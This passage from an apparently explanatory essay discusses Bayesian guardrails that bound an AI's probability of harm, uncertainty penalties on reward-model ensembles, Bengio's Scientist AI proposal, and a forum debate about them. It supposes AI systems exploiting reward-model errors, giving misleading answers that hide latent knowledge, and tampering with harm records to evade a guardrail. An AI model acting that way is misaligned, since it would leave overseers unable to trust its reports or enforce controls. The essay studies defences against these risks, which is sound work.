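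Bengio and colleagues tested the rules in a small game with ten possible actions, each described by ten random yes-or-no features. A hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determined the average reward of each action, so there were 1,024 candidate lists. The game exploded if a reward was too high, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes, each lasting up to 25 steps or until an explosion.

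The worst-case guardrail's performance depended on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. When $\alpha$ was close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. In between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the posterior average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse. Since each list had a prior weight of 1/1,024, a 95 per cent guarantee would require $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, where the guardrail was far too cautious. The experiment illustrates the trade-off between safety and reward but does not show that the worst-case guardrail is better in practice.

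Even with a guardrail that used the true probabilities, the agent's death rate was high when the guardrail allowed actions with up to a 10 per cent risk of death. Twenty-five actions at that risk would kill the agent 93 per cent of the time. A limit on the risk of each action therefore has to account for how many actions the system will perform.

In this game, the computer could enumerate every explanation, always including the true one. For a powerful system, the rules assume a "Bayesian oracle" that supplies the posterior. Matt MacDermott, a co-author, agrees in a forum post about the paper that obtaining the oracle is the hard part. Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power can bring estimates closer to the true posterior without more data. But even the true posterior can be wrong about harm if the data contain too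 little evidence.

### Penalising uncertain rewards

Developers can apply a cheaper form of pessimism when they train a language model to maximise the score of a learned reward model. Such training can push the language model towards unusual answers that the reward model overrates. If the developer trains $K$ reward models with scores $r_1,\dots,r_K$, the language model can receive a reduced reward,

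$$r=\bar r-\lambda\,s,\qquad\text{or}\qquad r=\min_k r_k,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score, $s$ is the standard deviation between the scores, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose three reward models each give a familiar answer 6 points, and give an unusual answer 12, 9 and 3. The unusual answer wins on the average, by 8 to 6. With $\lambda=1$ its reward falls to about 4.3, and under the minimum it falls to 3, so the familiar answer wins.

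The method assumes that the reward models give different scores where they are wrong. If all three have learned to reward a confident tone, they may each give a confident falsehood 9 points, and neither formula reduces its reward. Training makes such shared mistakes matter more, because answers that every reward model overrates get the highest rewards. Reward models that start from the same pretrained model may share many mistakes, since shared pretraining removes much of the disagreement between language models.

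The conservative reward model of Kang, Wallace and colleagues also made a language model's answers more truthful, which supports caution about unfamiliar answers. However, it was a single model trained on different examples, so the result does not show whether penalising disagreement between models would produce that caution.

### Scientist AI

A guardrail is of little use if the model that estimates harm has goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) therefore proposes "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts the world without acting to change it. To keep the system from developing goals, its training objective would not depend on interactions with the real world. One intended use is to help researchers build more capable AI safely.

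*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the proposal into a partly formal safety argument. The paper's Predictor estimates the posterior probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts from claims. For example, if a website describes a chemical as harmless, the data record only that the website made this claim. The Predictor has to weigh the claim against the rest of the evidence to estimate whether the chemical is harmless. This should discourage it from simply repeating what people write.

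The Predictor can answer directly or average over explanations that a second component, the Explainer, proposes in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues say a network's direct answers may be brittle on unfamiliar inputs, and they expect the explanations to make its predictions more general and coherent. A guardrail then compares the odds of harm from an action with the odds from abstaining, and blocks the action if the increase exceeds a set limit. If abstaining from the software patch carried a risk of 0.001, installing it at an average risk of 0.019 would multiply the odds of harm by about 19. Because the guardrail uses the Predictor's overall probability, a low-weight explanation that predicts disaster affects the decision only in proportion to its weight, unlike under the worst-case rules.

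The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues group possible Predictors by their training loss, before training has favoured any of them. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase the share in any group. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in each group, and training made dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

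Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They argue that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem does not prove either, so the protection it offers depends on how strong they are.

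The theorem also does not cover honest mistakes that result from too little data or computation. Suppose the training data contain almost nothing relevant to a new chemical's toxicity, and the posterior gives it a low probability of harm. A Predictor that matches this posterior is honest and accurate by the paper's standard, even if the chemical is deadly. Bengio and colleagues say that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior recognises such hazards. They recommend wider safety margins and abstention when uncertainty is large, but this helps only if the prior leaves the model uncertain about the chemical.

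By 2026 Scientist AI was still a design, with much still unspecified. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for separating facts from claims but do not provide a complete algorithm. According to Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio, the method could use almost all the data and techniques behind current AI models and need not cost more. Testing that claim would require a trained system. *AI Safety* (2026) gives Scientist AI a more limited role, as a predictor of risk alongside independent verification and operational controls.

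### Would an ensemble do as well?

In the forum discussion, Skalse argued that ordinary machine learning keeps only one hypothesis and therefore often makes confident mistakes in new situations. One of Skalse's examples was a network meant to distinguish types of tank that instead learns to distinguish night from day. A Bayesian system could keep both rules and detect when they give different answers.

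Greenblatt replied that if the prior comes from neural networks, many networks in the posterior will have learned the same wrong rule, and that with a different prior, developers could simply regularise an ordinary network to match it. Skalse accepted that under a neural-network prior, a Bayesian learner should in the limit behave much like a large ensemble. Others have made a similar connection, including Wilson and Izmailov (2021) in *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference*.

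Skalse nevertheless suggested four possible advantages of an explicitly Bayesian method. It might approximate the posterior with far less computation than a huge ensemble, make guarantees easier to prove, and reason better about very improbable events, such as an AI system carrying out one particular complex plan. Its prior might also be easier to inspect or change. Greenblatt found the first three unpromising. An inspectable prior would be useful, but Greenblatt thought the benefit would come from building interpretable models, and that an ensemble of those would probably provide most of it.

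The patch example shows where a more efficient approximation could help. If each ensemble member were an independent draw from the posterior, ten members would miss the explanation with weight 0.02 about 82 per cent of the time, and it would take 149 members to have a 95 per cent chance of including it. A method that searched directly for plausible explanations under which harm is high could find it much sooner. But Bengio, Cohen and colleagues list an efficient search of this kind as an open problem, so the advantage remains hypothetical for large models.

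Skalse's point about guarantees has better support. The theorems of Cohen and Hutter and of Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use the posterior weight of the true explanation, and an ensemble of ordinary networks has no comparable guarantee. But the theorems require a prior that includes the true explanation and a posterior that nobody can compute for a powerful system. They show that a guarantee is possible in principle, but they don't show that an available Bayesian network would be safer than an ensemble.

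Earlier experiments support parts of both positions. Exact inference with a ReLU network's prior can leave a model certain far from its data, which supports Greenblatt's doubts about neural-network priors. He is therefore right that Bayesian inference gives no general protection against spurious correlations. But regularisation does not always reproduce what a posterior would do, so an ensemble and a posterior can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. With MNIST's always-black pixels, for example, separately trained networks agree where posterior samples disagree.

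Greenblatt also asked how a system that is conservative over a million models could do anything. Skalse answered that models can disagree about details and still agree about what matters. Someone who picks a random building has almost no chance of guessing its floor plan but can be nearly certain that it has a door. When the concern is harm, such a system can act usefully only if the plausible models agree that some useful actions are safe. In the exploding game, they often did not when $\alpha$ was small.

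### Knowledge that a model does not report

Greenblatt also objects that a very capable model may understand an unfamiliar situation well and still give a misleading answer. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to report what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*. If every plausible model has learned to say what a human would believe, they may all give a dangerous action a 0.001 probability of harm. The average and the worst case are then both 0.001, so a rule based on either one fails to block the action.

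Skalse replied that the model of the world need not be an agent with goals, and that developers could train it to directly predict the quantities that define harm. It would need to cover only what matters for a given safety requirement. In Skalse's chess example, learning the rules is much easier than learning to play well. A position unfamiliar to the player may therefore be familiar to the model of the rules, which a verifier could use to check the player's moves. If the model's predictions failed, the system could switch to a safe mode. Skalse's reply is a good answer for narrow requirements, such as never tampering with a particular sensor. For broad ones, Greenblatt doubts that a model could predict harm without being nearly as capable as the AI it checks.

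Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer for faulty measurements. Suppose one explanation predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system *records* harm. While the records are accurate, both explanations fit the data equally well, and with a small enough $\alpha$, the plausible set contains both. If the first explanation also counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper. But this protection depends on keeping the first explanation in the set, and once tampering has succeeded, the false records become evidence against that explanation.

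Scientist AI is meant to expose hidden knowledge by having the Explainer state its reasons in language and by penalising inconsistent probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues concede that a network could still have internal knowledge that never appears in those statements. They argue that exploiting this knowledge to cause serious harm would require a coordinated pattern of false predictions, which they treat as rare in their theorem. Greenblatt's objection therefore still applies to any method that relies only on disagreement between models. Scientist AI's reply depends instead on how the Predictor is trained, and experiments have not yet shown that such training produces honest answers in a highly capable model.
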